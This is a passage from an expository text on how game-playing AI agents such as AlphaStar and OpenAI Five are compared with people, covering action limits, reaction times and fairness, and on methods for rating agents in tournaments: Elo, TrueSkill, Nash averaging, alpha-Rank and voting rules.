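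AlphaStar could still select any set of its own units anywhere on the map, while people have to prepare control groups in advance. It chose target locations from a single grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map, so it could be more precise than a person outside the camera's view but was less precise inside it. The interface also gave it information that people have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy unit's armour upgrades and the time until its weapon can fire again.

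Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit its extra freedom in selecting and targeting, because its training kept it close to human play. Recorded games give some reason to doubt this. People who believed they had played AlphaStar on the ladder shared recordings, and Korzekwa notes that the opponent in them never used control groups, though every other high-level player he had seen did. An agent that can select any units directly doesn't need control groups, so it saves the actions people use to set them up and switch between them.

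Vinyals and colleagues support their claim with a statement by TLO, who wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that it was better than people in some respects and worse in others. With the camera, it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once.

TLO had played a match against the earlier version, so he was well placed to compare the two. However, his approval is not an independent check, because he was one of the paper's authors and had advised DeepMind on the limits. It is also a personal impression, not a measurement. Still, he said the agent now felt very different from the one in the first matches, which lends some support to the people who had complained about those matches.

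Two delays slowed the agent's reactions. It acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation. With each action, it also chose how long to wait before observing again, and it could not respond to anything new during that wait. The waits averaged 370 milliseconds and could last several seconds.

We can estimate the agent's average reaction time to a surprise from these figures. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, an event at a random moment would come on average 185 milliseconds before the next observation. Adding the 110 milliseconds gives 295. The true average is higher, because the waits vary in length and a random event is more likely to fall within a long one. Such an average is not unusually fast for a person. But the agent chose its own waits, so it could look more often during a fight and might then react in little more than 110 milliseconds. Vinyals and colleagues give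 the distribution of waits over whole games, which does not show how long the waits were in combat.

### Why 22 actions can count as more than 500 APM

Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, but StarCraft II's own counter recorded much higher peaks for AlphaStar during the ladder games. The table gives the counter's figures for the final agents and for people. The "99.9%" columns show the rate that a player stayed below for 99.9% of the time.

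| Race | AlphaStar: average | 99.9% | Maximum | People: average | 99.9% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 554 | 755 | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 537 | 621 | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

DeepMind's limit and the game's counter measure actions differently. Under the limit, one action is a complete order that specifies the units, the command and the target. The game's counter adds two for a command with a target, such as an attack or a move, and one for a command without a target. It also adds one for selecting units and nothing for moving the camera.

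Twenty-two attack orders in five seconds therefore add 44 to the counter, or 528 APM. If selecting the units also adds one each time, the total is 66, or 792 APM. The 99.9% figures for Terran and Protoss are close to 528, and the maximum for each is below 792.

The Zerg agent's peaks were higher still, probably because of repeated orders. AlphaStar's actions include an option to repeat an order, and the limit ignores the duplicates. Zerg players often repeat one command to produce many units at once. This explanation fits the numbers, but Vinyals and colleagues say only that converting between the two counts is not simple, and they do not report which actions made up the peaks.

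The peaks for people are even harder to interpret. A rate of 4,199 APM is about 70 commands a second, far more than anyone can type. Korzekwa explains that a computer with the right settings can repeat a held key more than 100 times a second, which would register as more than 6,000 APM. AlphaStar's recorded peaks were substantially lower than those of people, as Vinyals and colleagues write, but this is weak evidence of who gave more useful orders in a fight.

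StarCraft II also reports *effective actions per minute*, which excludes commands that have no effect, such as selecting a unit that is already selected. Vinyals and colleagues use this measure in their main comparison with people. It is the better choice, but it still counts holding down a key to produce ten units much like making ten precisely aimed attacks.

Programs that analyse recorded games may count actions differently again. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, a page in a wiki about the older StarCraft: Brood War, notes that there is no standard way to calculate APM. In the shared recordings of suspected AlphaStar games, the highest peak Korzekwa saw was 380, outside combat. DeepMind's table lists much higher maximums for all three races. Korzekwa looked at fewer games and may have counted actions differently, so the two sets of numbers need not conflict. But comparing the 495 APM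 of December 2018 directly with the 621 in the table would not show that the agent had become faster.

The limit is also weak because it restricts only the total number of actions in five seconds. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, or about 22 steps per second, so an agent that acted on every step could use its whole allowance of 22 actions in one second and then stay idle for the next four. An additional limit on actions per second would have prevented such bursts.

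### What happened when DeepMind changed the limits

To measure how much speed contributes, Vinyals and colleagues trained new agents under different action limits, from zero to twice the standard limit, and with no limit. Each agent learned on one map, playing Protoss against Protoss. They then rated the agents in games against a fixed set of other agents, using an Elo scale on which a bot that never acts is rated 0.

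The agent with the standard limit did best, with a rating of 1,540. Tighter limits made the agents significantly weaker, as expected, but looser limits also made them weaker.

This is surprising because an agent can always leave extra actions unused. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may spend their training perfecting control in fights and learn a smaller range of strategies. If better control is enough to win most practice games, they gain little from trying other strategies. Measuring how varied the agents' strategies were under each limit could test this explanation.

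Extra speed did not help in the experiment, but this does not refute the complaint about the first matches. The opponents were agents, which do not tire or misclick, and extra speed might help more against people. Each agent also trained under its own speed limit, so the results combine the effect of speed during a game with its effect on what the agent learned. A direct test would have one trained agent play similar human opponents under several speed limits.

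DeepMind did test the agent that only imitated people under a range of limits, without retraining, by having it play against itself. The standard limit did not affect its performance, so that limit leaves enough room for the kind of play the agent copied from people. The test is less informative about the final agents, because reinforcement learning rewarded them for winning and may have taught them to use every action they were allowed.

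Agents played worse when they had to use a camera. Vinyals and colleagues tested agents trained by imitation against Elite, the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. The agent that could see the whole map won 96% of its games and the agent with a camera won 87%, so the camera more than tripled the share of games that the agent failed to win. Further training may reduce this handicap, since DeepMind had earlier found a league-trained agent with a camera to be almost as strong as one without. But that finding came from games between agents, and human opponents may be better at exploiting what an agent's camera doesn't show.

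### OpenAI Five's reactions and view of the game

Each player controls only one hero in Dota 2, so the number of commands matters less than in StarCraft II. Berner and colleagues consider reaction time the key measure of dexterity. OpenAI Five took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event, while people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent observes every fourth frame. The game then runs for four more frames while the network computes an action. The agent therefore responds after five frames (167 milliseconds) if an event happens just before an observation, and after eight frames (267 milliseconds) if the event just misses one. The mean of these is 6.5 frames, which gives the average of 217 milliseconds.

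The 33-millisecond difference probably understates OpenAI Five's advantage in a fight, because the human figure of 250 milliseconds comes from controlled experiments. A Dota 2 player in a fight has to notice which of ten heroes has acted, recognise what it did and choose a response. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that 250 milliseconds is probably too low for this. OpenAI Five's reaction time is the same however much is happening, so its advantage is probably largest in big fights.

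*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collects criticisms of the match conditions. The AI researcher Mike Cook thought the agents interrupted enemy spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though their reaction time was nominally close to a human's. An article on the news site Motherboard compared the agents to a team with telepathy and programmable mice. Tournaments have disqualified human players for using such mice.

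The comparison with programmable mice refers to how the agent gives orders. It sends the game an ability and a target directly, without a mouse, while a person has to press a key and then move a cursor to the right spot. Canaan and colleagues note that programs are also much better than people at judging whether a target is within range of a spell.

"Telepathy" exaggerates a real difference between the agents and human teams. The five copies of the network that control the heroes each receive nearly the same data at the same moment, while human teammates look at different parts of the map and have to tell each other what they see.

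OpenAI Five also receives data on everything its team can see, including the exact health of each unit, 7.5 times a second. A person sees part of the map in detail and has to click on other places and units to learn more. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the data leave out a few small details that people can find. They do not believe these differences significantly bias the comparison.

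The agent's developers say they gave it data directly from the game instead of screen images because they were interested in strategy rather than vision, and because producing images for every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation. These are good reasons for building the agent this way, but they don't show how much the agent gained from it.

The match record partly supports their view. OpenAI Five already received the game as data when it lost to professional teams in August 2018, and by October it had begun its run of twelve wins. In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the environment, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Since agents with much the same observations and actions varied so much in strength, the interface alone cannot explain why OpenAI Five beat professionals.

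The interface may still have been necessary for OpenAI Five's wins. The agent relied heavily on large group fights, and Berner and colleagues describe it as having a very finely tuned sense of when a hero with little health could risk attacking. Both habits suit a player who always knows every visible hero's exact health. People are usually more cautious with a weakened hero, which is reasonable when they have to estimate the danger at a glance. The interface therefore probably helped OpenAI Five in fights, but it is impossible to tell how much from the match results.

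In Capture the Flag, strong human players seldom beat the agents even when the agents had a built-in delay as long as OpenAI Five's slowest reaction time. A similar experiment in Dota 2 would need to vary both the delay and how much of the map the agent can see at once.

### Whether a completely fair match is possible

Canaan and colleagues describe a common view that a competition is unfair if one side benefits substantially from something that should not affect the game. What should affect it depends on the game. Physical strength should matter in weightlifting but not in chess. Hand speed has always been part of StarCraft, so a rule that made it irrelevant would change the game.

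A reader who commented on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* considered the debate about fairness misguided. The reader argued that skilled people also beat beginners without having to outsmart them, and that researchers who want to test long-term planning should choose a game that people can win only by planning. Stratego, the board game in which Ataraxos beat the world champion, comes close because it has hidden information but does not reward physical speed. But such games do not test whether an agent can divide its attention under time pressure, which is much of what makes StarCraft II hard.

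Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven dimensions of fairness. The table applies them to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five.

| Dimension | What it compares | In StarCraft II and Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | Agents receive exact values for units, while people look at a screen |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | Agents send commands directly, while people use a mouse and keyboard |
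| Experience | Time spent playing | The AlphaStar agents of December 2018 had each played for up to 200 years of game time |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have learned about the game | AlphaStar learned from recorded human games, and OpenAI Five had scripts for buying items |
| Compute | Computing power, energy or cost | The final AlphaStar agents each trained for 44 days on 32 specialised chips, but needed only one consumer graphics card to play |
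| Psychological | Effects of fear, stress and tiredness | These affect only people |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | People can guess that a dragon is dangerous before they have ever played |

Sports usually regulate only the first two dimensions, for example with weight classes and bans on certain drugs. More knowledge, deeper calculation and steadier nerves count as skill in a match between people, but many people find the same advantages unfair in a machine.

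Canaan and colleagues argue that trying to remove all these differences leads to absurd results. Giving the human player the same aids as the machine would, in the extreme case, mean letting a copy of the program choose the person's every move, so the program would be playing itself. Forbidding the machine any technique that seems like mere calculation would mean that no victory could count, because everything a program does is calculation.

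If the agent learned from screen images and moved a real mouse with a robotic arm, its input and output would be closer to a person's, but the match would then largely test vision and robotics. Even an agent that plays from images can judge distances better than a person, while the person better understands what the images mean. Complete fairness on all seven dimensions would require a machine that was essentially a human being with a human past. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison exists, and that success in a single game cannot show human-level intelligence.

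The argument works well against that large claim but is much weaker against narrower ones, such as the claim that an agent can beat professionals under a stated set of limits. Canaan and colleagues say that benchmarks still have value when people and machines play under very different conditions, partly because later research often removes some of the machines' advantages. DeepMind did this when it gave AlphaStar a camera and a stricter action limit. Canaan and colleagues also point out that very fast action could be useful outside games. That is a reason to build fast agents, but it does not help determine whether the person or the agent has the better strategy.

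How much we can learn from an unequal match depends on which side had the advantage. When OpenAI Five lost at The International in 2018, its reactions and its view of the map were at least as good as its opponents', so these were not enough to win. AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 are harder to interpret because it had faster and more exact control than its opponents. Korzekwa cautiously concludes from these wins that either AI can plan far ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or StarCraft II requires less of this than it seemed to.

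The ladder test offers a better comparison. The agents that only imitated people also selected units directly and received exact values, yet they ranked far below the final agents. The interface alone therefore cannot explain the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement may still have come from learning to use the interface better, for instance by aiming more precisely in fights, and this cannot be separated from better strategy using the ratings.

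## Tournaments between agents: ratings, cycles and what one number hides

OpenAI Five played professional teams on only a handful of days during its ten months of training, while the training system produced new parameters about once a minute. Developers therefore track an agent's progress mainly through games against other agents. These games are inexpensive, can run at any hour, and are still informative when no available person can beat the agent. AlphaStar's league also used the results of such games to choose opponents.

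A *payoff matrix* is a table of how often each agent in a set beats each of the others. AlphaStar's almost 900 players form about 400,000 pairs, too many to read, so developers usually condense the results into one rating per agent. This works well when agents that beat strong opponents also beat weak ones. In a non-transitive game they may not, and predictions of who would win based on the ratings can then be badly wrong.

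### How Elo and TrueSkill work

Elo gives each agent *i* a rating *r*ᵢ and predicts that it will beat agent *j* with probability

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The update after each game is the same as in the Generals.io ratings:

*r*ᵢ ← *r*ᵢ + *K*(*S* − P),

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is often 16 or 32. With *K* at 32, an agent gains 16 points for beating an equal. For beating an opponent rated 400 points lower it gains only 3, but it would lose 29 if it lost.

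Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that if every pair of agents plays equally often, Elo ratings settle when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The ratings therefore depend only on each agent's total wins, so two agents with the same total get the same rating even if they beat entirely different opponents.

TrueSkill, a system from Microsoft, also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is. It describes an agent's skill by a bell curve with mean μ, the best estimate, and standard deviation σ, the uncertainty. An agent's performance in a game is its skill plus random noise of size β, and the better performance wins. This gives

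P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

which has the same form as the Battle.net model. A result moves μ further if it is surprising or if the rating is still uncertain, and σ shrinks as games accumulate.

OpenAI set the initial σ to 25/3 and β to half of that. With these values, the formula gives a 92% win rate for a lead of 8.3 points once no uncertainty remains. Berner and colleagues give roughly 80% for the same lead on their own scale, and the figures below use that conversion.

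### OpenAI Five's scale

To measure OpenAI Five during training, the developers first built a pool of 83 reference agents and rated them in games against one another. They fixed the rating of an agent that acts at random at 0. On this scale, a hand-written script that can defeat beginners but not amateurs was rated about 105, and the version that beat OG was rated 254. A separate group of computers repeatedly downloaded the newest version of the agent and had it play 750 games against reference agents of similar strength. These games changed only the new agent's rating. This produced a new rating about every two hours.

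An agent rated 8.3 points above another is expected to win four games out of five, and the distance from 0 to 254 is about 31 such steps. Nobody could measure that distance directly, because the final agent would practically never lose to a random one. The developers avoided games between agents more than 10 points apart, because an almost certain result provides little information. The full distance therefore comes from adding up many comparisons between agents with similar ratings, which is valid only if skill is transitive.

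Berner and colleagues warn that the resulting curve is biased against earlier versions. All versions played under the final rules, but the older ones had trained under different rules, with fewer heroes and items. The developers updated the older agents' code so that they could still play, but this did not train them on the new rules. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from later versions being more familiar with the final rules. The curve bends upwards around the time the agent gained control of *buyback* (paying gold to revive a dead hero at once) and the developers moved to a major new version of Dota 2. The developers believe the older agents' handicap contributed to this bend.

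Most of the reference agents in the pool came from OpenAI Five's own training history, so the rating mainly measures how well the agent beats earlier versions of itself. An opponent with a different style could be much harder or easier to beat than its rating suggests.

### What happens to Elo in a cycle

Suppose agent A beats B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90% and C beats A in 90%. Each agent wins half of its games overall, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing. Every prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points, and playing more games doesn't reduce the error.

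If an exact copy of C joins the tournament, B gains an opponent it usually beats, and A gains one it usually loses to. If all pairs play equally often, B wins 63% of its games, each copy of C wins 50%, and A wins 37%. The Elo ratings that fit these totals move B to the top, 72 points above the two copies of C, and put A 72 points below them, although no agent plays differently. Elo predicts from the 144-point gap that B will beat A 70% of the time, but B actually loses to A 90% of the time.

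This can easily happen in practice, because developers save versions of the same agent at regular intervals and so fill their pools with near-copies.

Elo can also rank agents in a questionable order when there is no cycle. Suppose X wins 55% of its games against each of Y and Z, while Y wins 95% of its games against Z. Y gets the higher rating because it wins more games in total, even though X usually beats it. Y is the better choice against an average member of this pool and X against its strongest member, so the right order depends on what the rating is for.

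Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for whether Elo can fit a payoff matrix. The *odds* of a win are its probability divided by the probability of a loss, so 90% is odds of 9. Elo ratings can reproduce all the win rates only if, for every three agents *i*, *j* and *k*,

log odds(*i* beats *j*) + log odds(*j* beats *k*) + log odds(*k* beats *i*) = 0.

In the example with A, B and C, the sum is 3 × ln 9, or about 6.6.

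They also found a cycle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with only a value network beat a version with only a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat an older program, Zen, every time, but Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Both players in Go see the whole board, so cycles don't require hidden information.

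Their first remedy, *multidimensional Elo*, gives each agent extra numbers besides its rating. In the simplest version there are two, *x* and *y*, and the predicted log odds of *i* beating *j* become

*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here the ratings are measured directly in log odds. If *x* and *y* give an agent's position on a plane, the extra term favours *i* when *j* lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.59 reproduce the 90% cycle exactly. For the Go programs, this version predicted the correct favourite in all three pairings.

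Multidimensional Elo assumes that a few extra numbers can capture the cycles. A game with many unrelated strategies and counter-strategies may need more numbers, and more matches to estimate them. The method is also better at predicting results than at ranking agents, because it no longer places them on a single scale.

### Cycles in AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles in AlphaStar's league in which three agents each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 of these cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

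The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because far more groups of three contain an exploiter than don't. If a quarter of the 900 players were main agents, like three of the twelve agents in training, there would be about 1.9 million groups of three main agents and 119 million groups with at least one exploiter. About one in 9,400 of the main-agent groups would be a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the others, so cycles would still be more than 200 times as common in groups with an exploiter.

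Chance can also create cycles. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that the true payoff matrix is rarely known and that researchers normally estimate it from a sample of games. If three agents are equally strong, each pair is equally likely to go either way in the sample, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

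*Game Arena* (2026) shows this effect in a tournament between language models. The complete data contained no cycles. Resampling the full set of games gave an average of 0.047 cycles per sample, but samples of only 1,000 games gave an average of 2.048. Cycles that disappear as the number of games grows are probably sampling noise.

The 70% threshold partly protects AlphaStar's count from cycles that arise by chance. If three equally strong agents played 20 games per pair, they would form a cycle of this kind by chance about four times in 10,000. Across the league's 121 million groups of three, that rate would produce fewer than 50,000 cycles.

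The main agents formed almost no cycles partly because of how they trained. Training concentrated on the past players that were hardest to beat, which removed the losses that would complete a cycle. The low count therefore shows that the method worked within the league, but strong StarCraft II strategies in general may still form cycles.

A smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues shows what a rating can leave out. They used the same setup as in their test of action limits, without exploiters, and varied only how the agents chose their opponents. Besides Elo, they recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

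| Opponents during training | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half current self, half past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,540 | 71% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |

The gap of 21 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of games, so by rating alone the two methods are practically equal. But the agent that played only against its current self typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its ancestors. It had forgotten how to answer old strategies, as agents in pure self-play can. Agents that trained only against past versions didn't forget, and won about 70% of games even against the past version they did worst against. But they were much weaker overall, with Elo ratings of 1,143 and 1,273 depending on how they chose among those versions. Training against both kinds of opponents produced a high rating without the forgetting.

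### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating that does not change when copies of an agent are added. They imagine a second game in which two people each choose an agent from the payoff matrix, and the agents then play. Either person can choose at random, for example A half the time and B half the time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither person can gain by changing only their own. In this game, an equilibrium choice is a mix of agents that no agent or mix can beat on average.

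The calculation has three steps. The first is to convert each win rate into log odds, which gives a matrix **A** whose entry *A*ᵢⱼ is positive if *i* usually beats *j*. The next is to find an equilibrium mix *p*\*, a list of probabilities that sum to 1. There may be several, so Balduzzi and colleagues take the one that spreads its probability most evenly, which is always unique. Each agent's rating is then its average log odds against that mix:

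rating of *i* = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *p*\*ⱼ.

For A, B and C, the mix is one third each, and all three agents have a rating of 0. When we add the copy of C, the two copies split C's third into one sixth each. All the ratings stay at 0, as they should, since no agent is better than the others. If one agent beats all the rest, the mix consists only of that agent, and every other agent's rating is its log odds of beating that agent.

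The equilibrium can also help check whether training keeps returning to old strategies. Vinyals and colleagues computed it for all the league's players at successive points in training, and recent players held most of the weight. For example, one player had weight in the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 but none five days later, when newer players dominated that player. If the league had been rediscovering old strategies, old players would have kept or regained their weight.

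Nash averaging assumes that the opponent that matters is the toughest one in the pool. This suits questions about exploitability but can be too strict for ordinary opponents, since a loss to a rare counter-strategy may count for more than hundreds of wins. The ratings are also a poor guide to how agents compare against opponents outside the equilibrium mix. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Nash averaging on sets of tasks, where a few tasks may decide the outcome despite plenty of other data. It adds that because Nash averaging ignores copies of a task, users have no way to give an important task more weight.

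The mix can also change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, the first agent's results improve slightly and its share of the mix jumps from half to all, because it no longer loses to its only remaining rival. When win rates are estimated, a few lucky games can cause such a jump. The value of the mix is more stable than its membership, so a mix computed from slightly wrong win rates is still hard to beat.

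### Relative population performance

In a highly cyclic game it may make little sense to ask which agent is best, but we can still ask which group of agents is better. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define *relative population performance* for this purpose. Two people each choose from a different group, and both choose optimally. If *M*ᵢⱼ is the result when agent *i* from the first group plays agent *j* from the second, and *p* and *q* are the two equilibrium mixes, then the first group's performance is

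Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *M*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ.

We can apply this to the cycle, using win rates as the results. A group that contains only A scores 10% against the group of A, B and C, because the other side chooses C. If the first group has A and B, its best mix is to play A two thirds of the time and B one third, which scores 37%. With all three agents it scores 50%. Each new agent raises the score by covering a weakness, although all three have the same Elo rating.

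Under this measure, adding an agent to a group can never lower the group's score, because the group's owner can choose not to use it. In a game without cycles, the score depends only on the best agent in each group.

Vinyals and colleagues used it to compare leagues. A league of main agents alone scored 6%, while leagues that also had exploiters scored at least 35%. Adding both kinds of exploiters also raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,824.

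These scores describe a whole league and may be far better than those of any single agent that a person plays against. They are relevant to the matches of December 2018, in which DeepMind used a different agent for each game, but less relevant to the ladder, where a single agent played each race.

The score also assumes that both sides choose optimally, so it doesn't measure how well a group exploits mistakes. Suppose one group plays rock-paper-scissors with 90% wins along the cycle and another with 60%. The two groups can still tie when both mix their agents optimally, although the first would win far more often against an opponent who always played rock. This adapts an example that Balduzzi and colleagues use to show that finding a game's equilibrium is not the same as mastering the game.

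### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks agents using a model of evolution. The model starts with a population of *m* players who all use the same agent. One player switches to another agent at random. Players then compare results in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better, until everyone uses the same agent again. The process repeats with a new switch.

The chance that the newcomer takes over the population is

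ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−*m*αΔ)),

where Δ is how much better the newcomer does than the current agent, and α sets how strongly players prefer the better result. If Δ is 0, the chance is 1/*m*. Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate the method with rock-paper-scissors, using 50 players and an α of 0.1. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, Δ is 2 when paper enters a population of rock, so paper takes over with a probability of about 18%. An equally good newcomer would have a 2% chance, and scissors would have about one in 100,000.

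α-Rank scores each agent by the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, each gets one third. Agents that the population abandons for good get almost nothing.

α-Rank also works for games with more than two sides and games in which one player's gain isn't another's loss. Computing a Nash equilibrium can be infeasible in these games, while the computation α-Rank needs grows only moderately with the number of combinations of agents. This advantage matters less for StarCraft II duels and Dota 2 matches, because they have two sides with opposed interests, and equilibria of such games are easy to compute once the payoff matrix is known.

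α-Rank represents cycles, but it does not ignore copies. In the example with two copies of C, a population that uses A can lose to either copy, so it leaves A twice as quickly as it leaves B. With a large α, the population spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of the others. B therefore comes out on top, just as it does with Elo.

The ranking also depends on α. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, recommends setting α high enough for the ranking to match the theory behind it. But as α grows, the ranking increasingly depends only on which agent does better, not by how much. A 51% win rate then counts like a 99% one, and a few games can reverse the result between two closely matched agents.

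*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) reports Elo ratings for its agents but checks them with α-Rank, because a single scale cannot represent cycles. It also uses a statistical model that predicts draws separately, since Elo treats a draw as half a win.

### Methods from voting theory

Elections can also produce cycles, with one majority preferring A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Voting theorists have long studied rules for such cases, and researchers apply these rules to agents by treating the agents as candidates and the results of games or tasks as votes. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the example of 57 Atari games, with the agents ranked in each by average score. Only the order within each game counts, so the scores don't have to be converted to a common scale.

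An agent that beats every other agent head-to-head is a *Condorcet winner*. The *Copeland score*, in one common form, is the number of opponents an agent beats in most games minus the number it loses to. A Condorcet winner always has the highest Copeland score, so this method would rank X first in the earlier example, where Elo ranked Y first. But the score ignores the size of each victory, and adding a copy of one agent can change the scores of others. Adding the copy of C raises B's score from 0 to 1 and lowers A's to −1.

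*Ranked pairs* accepts the victories one by one, from the largest to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. For the three Go programs, it accepts the policy version's 100% win rate over Zen, then the value version's 70% over the policy version, and skips Zen's 60% over the value version. This gives a clear ranking, with the value version first, the policy version second and Zen third, but it ignores the fact that Zen won most of its games against the value version. In the cycle of A, B and C, all the victories are the same size, so the order depends on how the rule breaks ties.

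Other voting rules allow for cycles with no single winner. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) builds on *maximal lotteries*, which pick a candidate at random, with probabilities given by a Nash equilibrium. The calculation is much the same as in Nash averaging. Because the best agent may depend on the situation, the paper looks for a separate equilibrium in each one. In StarCraft II, a situation could be a map or a pairing of races. Separate rankings need more data, though, because evaluators usually see only a few of the agents in any one situation.

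The table compares four methods on the cycle of A, B and C, using a large α for α-Rank.

| Method | A, B and C | After adding a copy of C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | All equal | B first, A last | Predicts wrongly whenever there are cycles |
| Nash averaging | All equal | All equal | A small change in results can change the mix abruptly |
| α-Rank | One third each | B 40%, the others 20% each | With a high α, narrow wins count like large ones |
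| Copeland score | All equal | B first, A last | Ignores the size of victories |

More complicated methods are not always necessary. In *Game Arena*, the voting methods ranked the language models in the same order as Elo, as we would expect when the full data contain no cycles. Comparing the rankings from several methods is an easy check. If they agree, a single rating is probably a fair summary of the pool, and if they disagree, the payoff matrix is worth examining.

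### Why cycles may be commonest at middling skill

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a common shape. If all possible strategies are arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and the width at each height shows how many cycles there are, the result looks like a spinning top. Few strategies are at the very bottom, because losing to everything takes deliberate effort. In the middle, many different styles are about equally good and counter one another. Near the top, few of these styles remain, because strong opponents can answer most of them.

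They prove part of this picture, that enormous cycles exist. In the proof, players spend the first minutes of a game making harmless movements that spell out an identification number. Each then looks up in a shared table which of the two should win, and they play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through every player. At 60 movements a second, players can send 36,000 binary digits in ten minutes, enough to identify 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ players. Nobody would play StarCraft II like this, so we learn little from the proof about cycles among sensible strategies.

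The evidence for the rest of the shape comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents for each of eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. Most agents looked ahead to varying depths, and some tried to lose. For each game, they found the Nash equilibrium, set aside the agents in it as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. A large layer indicates that many agents counter one another. The layers were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends.

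Records of human play fit this pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most cyclic play between ratings of 1,300 and 1,700, well below master level, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds a similar pattern in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

AlphaStar's league also produced a spinning top, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that this is the shape of the league and not necessarily of StarCraft II. None of AlphaStar's agents tried to lose, so the top should not have narrowed at the bottom. It did because later agents trained to beat the earliest ones, which had never trained to defend against them. The earliest agents therefore lost to nearly everyone, as agents trying to lose would have.

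If the account is right, it helps explain why a league needs many opponents. In simulated training on the board games, Czarnecki and colleagues repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a group with the weakest agent that could beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies, while groups above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest ones. A group has to be large enough to cover the styles at its current level, and fewer styles remain as it improves.

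It would also mean that a single rating becomes more reliable as agents get stronger. But an agent that ranks high in its own league may not be near the top of the whole game. Czarnecki and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can produce agents that beat the required opponents but are still easy to exploit, and that cycles may therefore cause more trouble for programs than for people.

Rating methods use only results among the agents in the pool, so none of them can show how an agent would do against a strategy that the pool lacks. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. AlphaStar's developers partly addressed this problem by keeping 17 test agents out of the league, each trained to follow a particular strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents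 did better against these test agents during training. But the developers picked the 17 strategies by hand, so the test covers only weaknesses they had already thought of.

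## Searching for strategies that beat the agent

A tournament shows how well an agent does against the opponents entered in it. To learn how badly the agent can lose, researchers have to look for an opponent that beats it. They can train one, or ask people to study the agent until they find a weakness.

### Exploitability and its lower bounds

Take a game between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The *value* of the game, *v*\*, is the average payoff that perfect play guarantees against any opponent. If *b*(π) is the best response to a fixed policy π, then

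exploitability of π = *v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π)),

where the last term is the average payoff of π against *b*(π). Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1 and a loss −1, so that the value is 0. Always throwing rock earns −1 per round against paper, so its exploitability is 1. A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, also does worst against paper but loses only 0.25 per round. Throwing all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

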